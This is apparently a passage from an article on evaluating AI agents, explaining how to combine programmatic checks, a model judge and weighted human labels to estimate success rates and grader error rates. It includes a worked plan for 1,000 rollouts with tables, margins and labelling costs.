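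Merad and colleagues tested such methods on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had labelled the assistant's behaviour a security risk in 52.5% of the conversations, while a model judge labelled it a risk in 65.5%. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the rate from those 100 and the judge's labels. The estimates were as precise as if they had used 143 to 157 expert labels without the judge, and the intervals contained the true rate as often as they should have. The judge therefore reduced the expert labelling needed by about a third, which is useful, but people still have to do most of it.

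### Labels from the wrong agent

Both corrections assume that the labelled rollouts represent the agent being tested. Drawing them at random from that agent's own rollouts is the simplest way to ensure this. Old labels, or labels from another agent, can give a precise but wrong answer.

Unlike the difference method, inverting the pass rate still works when the labelled set has a different success rate from the agent being scored, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, but 1 point too low for one that succeeds 70% of the time. Subtracting the first agent's 8 points from the second agent's 69% pass rate would give 61% instead of 70%.

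This is the main argument for inversion, but inversion only helps if the error rates are stable. In *RideWay*, a benchmark of agents that use tools, people relabelled 75 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with the judges on all 30 trajectories from the two higher tiers of models and disagreed on 7 of the 45 from the two lower tiers. The sample is small, and zero disagreements in 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%. But it would still be risky to apply error rates measured on the stronger models to the weaker ones.

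On the biology questions mentioned earlier, Fiedler found that correcting one judge's scores for two models with the same error rates gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was better. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, with an interval for the second that included zero. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model. If the values clearly differ, the models can't share a correction.

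Both methods also treat human verdicts as correct. If a camera angle misleads all the raters, the correction will reproduce their mistake.

### A plan for 1,000 rollouts

These methods work best together. A team with 1,000 rollouts from one agent could proceed as follows:

1. Use some earlier rollouts to write the success criteria, check that two people apply them alike, and improve the judge's prompt. Then freeze both.
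2. Run the programmatic check on all 1,000 rollouts, and rerun it wherever it produced no grade.
3. Have the model judge grade all 1,000 without seeing the program's verdicts.
4. Have people label every rollout on which the program and the judge disagree, plus a random one in six of the rest. The people should see neither verdict.
5. Have a second person label some of the same rollouts, to measure agreement.
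6. Weight the labels, and publish the success rate with both kinds of error for each grader.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) follows a similar order. It planned a random sample, compared two people's labels, compared the judge's labels with theirs, and only then froze the prompt. Anyone who changes the prompt to fix mistakes on the labelled sample needs newly labelled cases to test it, because the judge will look better on the cases used to improve it.

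Suppose the results are:

| Program | Judge | Rollouts | Labelled by people | Successes found | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 360 | 60 | 51 | 306 |
| Pass | Fail | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Fail | Pass | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fail | Fail | 480 | 80 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 300 | 139 | 414 |

Each randomly chosen label counts as six rollouts, so the 51 successes in the first row count as 306. Each disputed rollout counts once. With these weights, the estimated success rate is 41.4%. Counting all 300 labels equally would give 46.3%, because disputed cases make up 16% of the rollouts but more than half of the labels. Merad and colleagues' software uses the same principle to send people more of the cases a judge is unsure about. This works as long as every rollout had some chance of being selected and the evaluators know that chance.

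The table also gives the error rates of both graders:

| | Pass rate | Successes wrongly failed | Failures wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 42.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Judge | 46.0% | 11.6% | 16.0% |

The program misjudged about 174 rollouts and the judge about 142, even though the program's pass rate is almost right and the judge's is further off. A developer who wants to train on individual verdicts would be better off with the judge, but would not know this from the pass rates.

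Labeling only the 160 disputed rollouts and trusting the graders on the rest gives 360 + 24 + 60 = 444 successes, or 44.4%, which is three points too high. It misses the estimated 54 failures that both graders passed and the 24 successes that both failed. The program and the judge are likely to share mistakes like these when they rely on the same evidence, such as a confirmation page that appears even if the booking failed.

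Labelling only disputes also distorts the judge's error rates. The judge was wrong in 40% of the disputes but only about 14% of all rollouts, so the disputes alone greatly overstate its error rate. If we count every agreed verdict as correct, the judge appears to pass 7% of failures when it actually passed 16%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro had a related weakness, because people reviewed only the tasks that a filter had flagged.

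The 95% margin is about ±3.7 points for the agent's success rate on these 1,000 rollouts. The margin is about ±4.8 points for its success rate on similar tasks in general, or more if many of the rollouts repeat the same tasks. That second margin would be ±5.6 points with 300 labels chosen purely at random and no other grader.

At 5.4 minutes each, the 300 labels take about 27 hours, compared with 90 hours to label everything. At OSWorld-Pro's prices, the judge adds between about $30 and $820. The plan is not worthwhile for a robot with 50 recorded trials, because people could label all of them in about four and a half hours.

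While labelling, people can also fill in a short checklist for each failure, which shows developers what to fix. If two agents both succeed on a task, a pairwise comparison in the same session can show which did it better.

To test a successor agent, the team can reuse the program, the criteria and the judge's prompt, but it needs new human labels. If the team evaluates both agents with the full plan, on separate sets of 1,000 rollouts, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about ±7 points. That is usually enough to tell a 50% success rate from 60%, but a three-point improvement could easily be chance.
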